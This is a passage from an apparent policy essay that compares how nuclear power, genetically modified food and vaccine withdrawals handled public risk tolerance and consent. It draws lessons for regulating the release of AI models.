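In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with representatives of industry, universities and public interest groups. It asked for public comments on a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The goals had some democratic authority because the president appoints the commissioners and the Senate confirms them, but neither Congress nor the people living near reactors voted on the numbers.

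In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast American safety limits, which they describe as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation, with limits that AI companies choose for themselves. The contrast is fair, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was independent of the companies it regulated and published its drafts. But their example of an established nuclear threshold is Starr's pair of numbers, which came from an industry institute and were not adopted by the NRC.

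The NRC's health targets also leave out much of what people dread. They limit the risk to each person, so a reactor with 100,000 neighbours can meet the same target as one with 100, even though an accident at the first could kill far more people. The advisory committee wanted to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would have counted as about 4,000 deaths. The final health targets contain no such adjustment, although the NRC separately proposed that large releases of radiation should happen less than once in a million years of operation.

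The NRC also excluded sabotage from the 1983 version because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and it promised to keep that risk very low by other means.

In the final policy, the NRC did recognise one lesson of Three Mile Island, that severe damage to a reactor core could erode public confidence even apart from its effects on health. It aimed to provide reasonable assurance that no American plant would have such an accident. The agency used the goals mainly to judge its regulations, which plants still had to obey whatever their calculated risk.

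### Britain's tolerability of risk scheme

Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into Britain's proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

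HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the agency revised in 1992, separates tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further if possible. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. The scheme has three bands:

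| Band | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the existing precautions |

The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, which HSE chose because it was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It then set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Like Starr's method of revealed preferences, this approach treats the risks people live with as risks they accept, though miners and drivers at least get wages or transport in return.

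After a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. One reason it gave was that a new station could broadly meet this benchmark. The level of risk HSE considered tolerable therefore depended partly on what engineers could achieve.

In the middle band, British law requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. The higher the risk, the more they must be willing to spend relative to the benefit. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that in practice nuclear operators near the upper limit must spend up to ten times the value of the safety benefit, while those at the bottom need only match it. For a precaution that prevents £1 million of harm, the most an operator would have to spend ranges from £10 million near the upper limit to £1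 million at the bottom. A simple pass mark would give an operator no reason to improve after meeting it.

HSE also set a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. In the 1992 edition, it drew comparisons with other dangers Britain already lived with. One was Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament had discussed the reports on Canvey, and ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

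HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its later guide for all industries, turned this precedent into a general criterion. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year at a single industrial site. Unlike the American health targets, this limit depends on the number of victims. Yet under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical sites, the policy is not to enforce reductions in risks that are a concern only because of the total number of people they could kill.

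HSE admits that its upper limits on individual risk rarely determine how strictly a hazard is controlled, because public concern usually leads to stricter controls. Its example is domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s. That risk was broadly acceptable on average, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skimping on safety checks.

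Layfield hoped to base the scheme on public opinion, but by July 1988 only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988). HSE still concluded that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

### Where to put the waste

With nuclear waste, governments could find out more directly whether people would accept a risk, by asking the community next to a proposed site. In the United States, Congress made the decision instead. In 1987 it ordered the Department of Energy to stop studying other sites and consider only Yucca Mountain in Nevada for an underground repository. Nevada could object, but a majority in both houses of Congress could overrule it, and did so in 2002.

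Congress had offered Nevada $10 million a year before the waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada never accepted, and it fought the project in the courts and in Congress until the Obama administration abandoned it. By then the federal government had spent about $15 billion. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, had supported the repository, so Nevadans did not all agree.

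In Finland, a municipality can veto a nuclear facility and the government cannot overrule it. Eurajoki already had two reactors, and in January 2000 its council voted 20 to 7 to accept a nuclear waste repository. The municipality stood to gain property tax, and the waste company agreed to lease an old manor house from it and lend it money for a home for the elderly.

Sweden also let communities withdraw. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected the waste company's plans in local referendums in the 1990s, and the company left. Two municipalities with nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, stayed in the process. They agreed that the company would fund up to 2 billion kronor of local development, with three-quarters going to the municipality it did not choose, so the payment was not simply a reward for taking the waste. The company chose Östhammar in 2009, and the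 council gave its formal approval in 2020.

In 2010, Canada invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste repository. Its waste organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario in 2024, after both the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed. Ignace expects about C$170 million over the life of the project. In South Bruce, the other finalist, only about 51% of voters supported hosting it. A right to refuse resolves little until someone decides which communities have it. The Eagle Lake First Nation, which claims part of the chosen area as its territory, went to court because the organisation had not asked for its consent.

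Compensation alone does not secure public consent, and it can reduce it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents near a possible nuclear waste repository in Switzerland whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the researchers added an offer of generous yearly compensation. Some people may have seen hosting the waste as a civic duty until someone offered to pay them, while others may have taken the offer as a sign that the repository was dangerous.

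The Nordic successes don't clearly show how much consent mattered, because Eurajoki and Östhammar already knew the industry and many of their residents depended on it for jobs. Nevadans had no comparable reason to depend on a power plant elsewhere. But a real veto probably helped, since a community can consider an offer more calmly if it knows it can refuse. None of these arrangements could get consent from the people who will live above the waste thousands of years from now.

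### The deaths from closing reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Japan gradually shut all its reactors. Germany closed eight of its seventeen that year and the last three in 2023. These decisions reduced a risk that people dreaded, but the countries had to replace the electricity or do without it.

When Japanese power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuel, electricity prices rose by up to 38%, with the largest increases in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in cold weather because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which contain about 28%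 of Japan's population.

Radiation from the accident killed almost nobody in those years, but the evacuation is thought to have killed more than a thousand people, many of them elderly. The estimate for the closures assumes that prices caused the increase in cold-weather deaths, and it leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied how closing nuclear reactors in Germany affected air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They compared these predictions with what happened and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Using existing research on pollution and mortality, they estimated in 2019 that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, and they put the total cost to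 society at about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths.

If closing the German reactors caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have saved lives only if the reactors had posed a greater risk than that, such as a more than 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident killing 11,000 people. Someone who especially fears large disasters could apply the American committee's extra weight, which counts 11,000 deaths at once as about 71,000. The yearly chance would still have to exceed about 1 in 64, which is far above any serious estimate. Even unusual caution about catastrophes is therefore not enough to justify the closures on safety grounds.

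People could still have other reasons to want the reactors closed, such as nuclear waste or distrust of the operators, and Germany could have closed them while cutting coal faster. But the people who died from coal smoke had no more say in the decision than the neighbours of a reactor. Their deaths were scattered and hard to trace to any one cause, so they attracted much less attention than an accident would have.

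### Opinion and rules since 2025

Public dread of nuclear power can fade. *Devil's bargain*, a British parliamentary report by the Science and Technology Committee, describes how support fell after Fukushima and then recovered within about a year, though some of its evidence came from the industry. In the United States, the share of adults who told Pew they favoured more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

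American rules have loosened too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. He also told it to reconsider two foundations of radiation safety: the assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk, and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. In January 2026 the energy secretary had that duty removed from the Department of Energy's rules.

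Britain has kept its framework but is changing how regulators apply it. Fingleton, whom the prime minister had asked to speed up nuclear projects, found that safety targets had become much stricter than the public needed. In 2006, for instance, regulators lowered some radiation targets because the industry's average doses had fallen, not because new evidence suggested radiation was more dangerous. He recommended that the government, rather than regulators, define tolerable risk, because the definition depends on how society values nuclear power.

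The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepts much of this. It criticises a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources, or 130 times as much. But forty years after Layfield, the government again turned to experts, asking an independent panel to define tolerable risk for the industry by June 2026. HSE had said this was a question for Parliament and the public.

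### Differences between reactors and AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk from the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies. But HSE warned against taking a calculated chance of 1 in a million literally, because people can misunderstand a plant in ways that can't be predicted from those records. It was especially cautious about software, because nobody could test every combination of inputs. In 1992 it said that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate better than one in 10,000 uses for safety software, and it required a simpler hard-wired system as a backup.

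A frontier AI model is much harder to analyse than that software, and its makers have no similar record of failures to draw on. Many of its worst risks also come from deliberate misuse, which resembles the sabotage that the NRC left out of its goals because it had no way to measure the risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want regulators to set numerical limits for AI as they do for reactors, but those limits are of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets them.

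A nuclear site also has neighbours, so the NRC could limit the risk to people within one mile, and Finland could ask Eurajoki's council for consent. An AI model could harm people anywhere, and thousands of copies can run at once, so no town council could refuse on behalf of everyone at risk. The nearest equivalent would be a national government with the power to block a release, but people in other countries would still have no say.

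Parts of the British scheme do not depend on failure data or a fixed site. A regulator could require AI developers to keep adding affordable safeguards after they meet a minimum standard, and could demand more from those whose systems seem more dangerous. The reactor closures also give regulators a reason to estimate who would be harmed by delaying an AI system. That would be harder than in Germany, where researchers could see which coal plants replaced the reactors, because nobody has a record of the medical treatments or other benefits a delayed model would have produced.

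## What did genetically modified food show about objections that are not about safety?

The argument over nuclear power was largely about the chance and scale of an accident. The European argument over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered directly instead of by ordinary breeding, was broader. Opponents feared for their health and the countryside, but they also distrusted the companies that owned the seeds, doubted that the crops had any worthwhile purpose, and resented a change to their food that nobody had asked them about. A limit on risk doesn't address the last three objections, so it matters how common they are and whether people hold them independently of fears about safety.

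### Europe stops approving crops

The first GM foods in British shops, including a tomato paste, caused little controversy in the mid-1990s. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes the arrival of North American soya as a turning point. Exporters had mixed GM and conventional beans, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating. Britain was also recovering from the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, in which ministers had insisted that beef was safe before scientists linked the disease to human deaths.

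From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years, although no law imposed a halt. Approvals needed the support of national governments, and in June 1999 several of them, including France and Italy, said they would block new products until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved an imported GM sweetcorn in May 2004.

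### A national debate

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a public debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government had pledged to consider lay views alongside expert advice. An independent board with members from across the spectrum of opinion ran the debate, while other teams reviewed the science and the economics.

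The official evaluators were Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. They report that about 20,000 people attended open meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. Because anyone could take part, the board also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and then met again. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, covered the board's report, which found clear differences:

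| | People who chose to take part | Recruited groups |
|---|---|---|
| General mood | From doubt to outright hostility | Uncertainty |
| Growing GM crops in Britain | Just over half said never | Wait for more tests, firm regulation and proof of benefits to society |
| Benefits for developing countries | Most rejected the idea | Most accepted it, slightly more so after two weeks |
| Government and GM companies | Widespread distrust | Widespread distrust |

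Many of the strongest answers to the questionnaire had little to do with safety. Fruitnet reported that 93% of respondents thought profit rather than the public interest was driving GM crops, and 84% called GM farming an unacceptable interference with nature. McCarthy reported that the industry's trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman rejected this claim.

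The debate's respondents were more hostile to GM food than the country as a whole. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,363 people, interviewed immediately after the debate. Only 36% opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the two sets of answers in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* and found considerable ambivalence in the wider public alongside the outright opposition.

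In psychometric terms, GM food was more of an unknown risk than a dreaded one. In the representative survey, 74% agreed that GM food had unknown consequences, but only 31% said the idea filled them with dread. Distrust also extended beyond activists, since 55% disagreed that the government regulated GM food adequately.

In March 2004 the government announced that it had found no scientific case for a blanket ban on GM crops. It opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown that the weedkilling methods used with them harmed wildlife, and it agreed in principle to one type of maize. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up within weeks, saying that the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had only a minor influence and no clear input into policy. Britain ended up without commercial GM crops, as opponents had wanted, but mostly for reasons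 other than the ones they had given.

### From the trade ruling to the opt-out

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European halt. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the halt had caused undue delay. It also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based their bans on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe.

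After the ruling, governments needed a scientific case about health or the environment to justify a ban, even if voters mainly disliked the seed companies or wanted to protect traditional farming. Rules like these reward people for presenting every objection as a safety objection, which makes it harder to find out what they actually object to.

In 2015 the EU let member states refuse to grow an approved GM crop without disputing its safety assessment. They could cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries opted out for all or nearly all of their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom did so for some regions. Most never had to defend their reasons, because the law let them first ask the companies to exclude their territory and the companies did not object.

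The opt-out covered only cultivation. European farmers kept feeding their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya, and shops could sell the resulting meat and milk without a GM label. The opt-out therefore satisfied people who didn't want GM crops in local fields, but not those who didn't want to support the industry at all.

The EU is now loosening its rules for plants bred with newer methods such as gene editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), a Lithuanian government summary, says category 1 covers changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) treats these plants much like ordinary crops. Countries may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers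 may use neither kind, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

The rules will apply from 2028. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group critical of GM crops, describes them as deregulating the vast majority of the new plants. Seeds for category 1 plants will need a label but food from the plants will not, so shoppers who object to the method itself will find it harder to avoid. Ownership also remained contentious. The European Commission's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) mentions years of discussion about patents, which a safety assessment does not address.

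### Would opponents change their minds if the crops were safe?

In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock separates objections to the process of genetic modification from objections to its possible effects. Someone who objects to the process should still object even if the effects are good. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) tried to count such people in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*.

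In a survey of Americans, 64% of the 803 respondents who had paid attention and answered consistently opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Among these opponents, 71% also agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". This group, whom the researchers called absolutists, made up 46% of the sample and felt more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating GM food.

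Gray and Schein (2016) replied in *No Absolutism Here* that people cannot reliably say how they would judge a world they don't believe is possible. Most of us would agree that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but we oppose it because it harms children. When Gray and Schein reanalysed the data, perceived risk accounted for 24% of the variation in support for restrictions and disgust for only 1%. Even among the absolutists, those who saw more risk wanted more restrictions.

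This correlation is a serious problem for the claim that absolutists ignore harm, but it has another possible explanation. Under the affect heuristic, people who find GM food repulsive would also rate it as dangerous, so their risk ratings could be a result of their opposition as well as a cause. Scott and colleagues make this point themselves.

The question may also have confused people. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five further studies in which most apparent absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. Clarifying the question and screening out these people left almost no absolutists. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

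The original team still holds its view. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports surveys of 1,599 people in which 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France said they would oppose GM food regardless of the risks and benefits. These people were less willing than other opponents to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it. The question therefore identifies committed opponents, but this doesn't show that they would stay opposed if they became convinced that the food was safe. The studies that clarified the question suggest that many would not.

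### Does information bring acceptance?

Many scientists and officials long assumed that people reject a technology because they lack the facts, and that better information would lead them to accept it. Critics call this the deficit model. GM food seems to fit it. In a Pew survey from the mid-2010s, 88% of American scientists but only 37% of the public thought GM food was safe to eat, the largest gap on any issue in the survey.

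Strong opponents do seem to know less. In another survey, 501 American adults rated their own understanding of GM food and then answered 15 true-or-false questions about science, including some on genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the higher they rated their own understanding. In Germany and France, the gap between self-rated and tested knowledge also grew with opposition, but the fall in test scores was not statistically significant. In a follow-up study, 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for opposing GM food.

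Although opponents know less about GM food, teaching them might not change their minds. People who think they already understand a subject have little reason to listen. In a pilot study by Scott and colleagues, some of the 355 participants read and rated ten arguments for GM food before stating their views, and the others stated their views first. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who saw the arguments first and 35% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was small, so it could also have missed a real drop of ten points.

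The results from the recruited groups in "GM Nation?" are harder to reconcile with the deficit model. After two weeks of reading, participants were more willing to believe in some benefits, especially medical ones, but they were also more worried about the risks and more convinced that nobody understood the long-term health effects. They chose many of their own sources, often second-hand reports from interested parties, so the exercise didn't test the effect of accurate information, but it does resemble how people ordinarily learn about a controversy.

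Labels may reduce opposition to GM food more than arguments do. In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require them, although Congress soon replaced its law with a national one. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys taken in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's requirement took effect. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition by about 19%.

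A label gives shoppers a choice, and people generally worry less about risks they can control. Vermonters may also have noticed that foods they had eaten for years contained GM ingredients and had done them no obvious harm. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its evidence is limited to one small state with a short-lived law. Still, the result is evidence against the industry's fear that shoppers would treat a label as a warning.

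### Golden Rice

A rich European who refuses GM food can easily eat something else, but Golden Rice is a harder case. Scientists modified it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced it in 2000 and arranged for poor farmers to grow and replant it without paying royalties, so the usual complaint about corporate profit was much weaker.

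More than two decades later, hardly anyone eats golden rice. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay, which they blamed on the power of the opposition. Their calculation assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Also in 2014, the institute developing the rice in the Philippines reported that it still yielded less than comparable local varieties.

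The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these technical problems, not activists, explained the delay. Protesters destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several. Potrykus mainly blamed regulation, which he thought had added years of work without making the rice safer. If he was right, opponents could have caused much of the delay indirectly, because public fear had helped to produce those rules.

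The estimate of 1.4 million life years therefore probably overstates the harm opponents did, though they probably did some. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, after breeders had overcome the main technical problems, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' groups and environmentalists petitioned against it. Opponents' responsibility for that later delay is much clearer. How much the delay matters depends on what other sources of vitamin A children have. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had already fallen from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, which suggests that vitamin supplements and better diets can prevent much of it.

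Some of the opponents were Filipino farmers with their own worries about seeds and markets, so this wasn't simply rich foreigners deciding for the poor. But the people who go blind are small children, who have no say in a court case or a European consultation.

### Objections to AI that a safety limit cannot meet

Some Americans object to AI in the same terms. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys in which between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI, depending on how it was used. Most opponents said that the consequences would not change their view. This measure has the weakness that Gray and Schein identified. But the researchers also gave some participants a task 75 or 573 days later in which using AI would help them. People whose earlier moral objections were stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) used AI 42% less. Opponents usually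 justified their views in practical terms, so their stated reasons may not reveal what bothers them.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied what makes people object. They compiled 100 actions involving AI, from drafting emails to launching nuclear weapons, and asked 589 Americans to judge 12 each. Participants ticked whether each action was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the differences in average acceptability. Adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%.

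Those figures probably exaggerate how systematically people think. They come from averages, and someone who dislikes a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. When the researchers gave equal weight to the views of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it, the five qualities explained 46.6%. Dishonesty and lack of accountability can also cause harm, so some of these objections may be about safety.

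The three people in the earlier example disagreed only about how likely a disaster was and how much risk to accept. Suppose a fourth person, D, agrees with A on both but opposes the release because it would give one company too much power, or because D never wanted machines to do this kind of work. Making the system a hundred times safer would satisfy C, but D would still object. A developer that responds to D with more test results repeats the mistake of the deficit model.

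D's objections call for different remedies. Competition law or public ownership could address the company's power, and a ban on particular uses could address an objection to their purpose. For people who simply don't want AI in their own lives, the closest equivalents to the European rules are labels and a right to refuse. These work best where an alternative exists. A reader can skip an article labelled as written by AI, but a job applicant gains little from being told that an employer screens candidates with AI if all the other prospective employers do too.

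A national opt-out would also be less complete than it seems. A country could forbid companies from offering a model to its residents and still import goods, software and news that people elsewhere had made with it, much as Europe kept buying GM soya. Refusal also harms some people, such as patients who would have had no other source of medical advice. Regulators would need to find out who loses from a refusal as well as who wants one. Public meetings open to anyone would be a poor way to do this, since "GM Nation?" mostly attracted people who had already made up their minds.

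## What did vaccine scares show about following public fear?

In the 1979 comparison of 30 hazards, lay people ranked vaccinations at or near the bottom for risk. Yet reports of rare injuries have several times led governments to suspend a vaccine or stop recommending it. These decisions are unusually good evidence of the harm caution can do, because the disease keeps spreading and researchers can estimate how many people it harms.

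### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Most medicines are for people who are already ill, but vaccines are for healthy people, usually children. Parents know what to blame if their child has a bad reaction soon after an injection, but they never find out whether a vaccine saved their child's life.

Many people also judge a harm more severely when someone's action caused it than when it followed from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard test, which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron developed. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine fully protects against it, but the side effects kill some children. Participants say whether they would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 in 10,000.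 Anyone who refuses when it kills 5 in 10,000 is choosing twice the risk of death for their child.

Many people do refuse at such levels, and their answers have some connection to real behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by Marco DiBonaventura and Gretchen Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to get a free flu vaccine.

The participants all see the same probabilities, so they can refuse the vaccine without misjudging the size of the risk. Some people may believe on reflection that they are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. That is a respectable moral view, but it is harder to defend when the person at risk is a child, who would presumably prefer the better chance of surviving.

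Refusing a vaccine also puts other people at risk, such as babies too young to be vaccinated. Parents may not think much about this. *Vaccination for adults and their children* cites a study in which only 11.3% of parents explicitly linked their decision to protecting the wider community.

### The withdrawal of RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and almost every child catches it by the age of five. In the 1990s it killed 20 to 40 American children a year and put about 55,000 in hospital. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, went on sale in the United States in 1998.

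The trials had produced weak evidence of a risk. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one case per 7,000 infants, a rate that would have produced only one or two extra cases in the trials.

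By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, and officials suspended the vaccine. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. An expert committee later used the decision as a worked example for the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. In *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*, it estimated what would have happened each year in the United States:

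| | Vaccine kept | Vaccine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| Deaths caused by the vaccine | 5.5 | 0 |
| Severe illnesses from either cause | 18,300 | 55,000 |

Keeping the vaccine would have prevented about 20 deaths from rotavirus a year and caused between five and six. On these figures, someone looking only at deaths would prefer withdrawal only if they considered a death from the vaccine more than three and a half times as bad as a death from the disease. The committee stressed that its numbers were illustrative, and the plausible ranges for total deaths overlap slightly (6.5 to 24 with the vaccine, 20 to 40 without). The difference in severe illness is much clearer.

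*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on meeting transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers, found that officials also withdrew RotaShield to protect public confidence in other vaccines during several unrelated controversies. This could have been a good reason. Vaccines against diseases such as measles save far more American lives than RotaShield would have, so a small loss of confidence in them could have caused more than 15 deaths a year. But officials were guessing how the public would react.

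### The cost in poorer countries

The American decision led to RotaShield's withdrawal worldwide. Bhan and Green (2011) report in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that rotavirus was killing about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia. A bowel blockage is also more dangerous where treatment comes late. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age* gives a death rate of up to 25% in developing countries, compared with about 1% in the United States.

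A rough calculation can compare the vaccine's harm with its benefit. Suppose 100 million babies a year in Africa and Asia had received RotaShield, one in 10,000 had developed a bowel blockage, and a quarter of those had died. The vaccine would have killed 2,500 babies a year. If it had prevented only half of the rotavirus deaths, it would have saved 250,000, or 100 for every baby it killed.

An American official and an African one could agree on every fact about RotaShield and still reach opposite decisions, because risk tolerance depends on the benefit. But in practice, a health minister would have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine that American officials had rejected for their own. According to the 2012 history, American decision makers foresaw the effect on other countries but did not intend it.

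Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because safety was not the only obstacle. Two replacement vaccines were approved in the United States in 2006 and 2008, but by July 2011 no low-income country had added either to its national programme, partly because of the price. *The global impact of rotavirus vaccines*, from DefeatDD, estimates that the vaccines saved 140,000 children between 2006 and 2019. RotaShield would have faced similar problems, but even a slow introduction could have saved tens of thousands of children.

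The delay had some benefits. The makers of the new vaccines tested each one on more than 60,000 infants. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* estimates that the current vaccines cause about one blockage in 46,000 vaccinated children, and that in 135 poorer countries they would prevent 74,000 deaths and cause 201. But a withdrawal can discourage companies from trying again. A director at GSK, which was developing one of the replacements, told MIT Technology Review that the company could easily have stopped at that point.

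### Japan stops recommending the HPV vaccine

In 1975 Japan suspended its vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus after two widely reported deaths. It resumed vaccination three months later, but many parents stayed away. In 1979 the country had 13,000 cases of these diseases and more than 20 deaths, according to *Cervical Cancer Protection in Japan*.

Nearly 70% of the girls eligible for the HPV vaccine were receiving it by 2013, when the news media began to report cases of widespread pain and movement problems after vaccination. That June, two months after adding the vaccine to the free routine programme, the health ministry stopped actively recommending it. Girls could still get it free, but uptake fell to 14.3% among those born in 2000, and to 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.2% among those born in the next three years.

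The ministry said the suspension would last only until it could give the public appropriate information, but it lasted almost nine years. During that time, Sadao Suzuki and Akihiro Hosono surveyed about 30,000 young women in the city of Nagoya and found no link between the vaccine and 24 reported symptoms. *Dynamic changes in Japan’s prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology* recounts a warning from the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee that decisions based on weak evidence "can result in real harm".

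In 2020 Kate Simms and colleagues used a model to estimate the deaths among women born between 1994 and 2007. They estimated that the fall in vaccination up to 2019 would eventually cause 5,000 to 5,700 more deaths from cervical cancer than if uptake had stayed at about 70%. They thought that vaccinating the women who had missed out could still prevent more than half of these deaths if Japan acted in 2020, but Japan did not resume recommending the vaccine until 2022.

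Most of the deaths in the model are decades away, and the total depends on how many women get catch-up vaccinations. But early evidence fits the prediction. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension* reports more infections with the two most dangerous types of HPV among the affected women, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21. The delay also helps explain why the policy lasted so long, since girls with unexplained pain were in the news immediately, when the women who will get cancer had no way of knowing it.

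### The Covid-19 vaccine pauses

By 10 March 2021, European authorities had reports of blood clots in 30 of the about 5 million people who had received the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. Within a week, 17 European Union countries had suspended it. The EU's medicines regulator announced on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the countries soon resumed using it.

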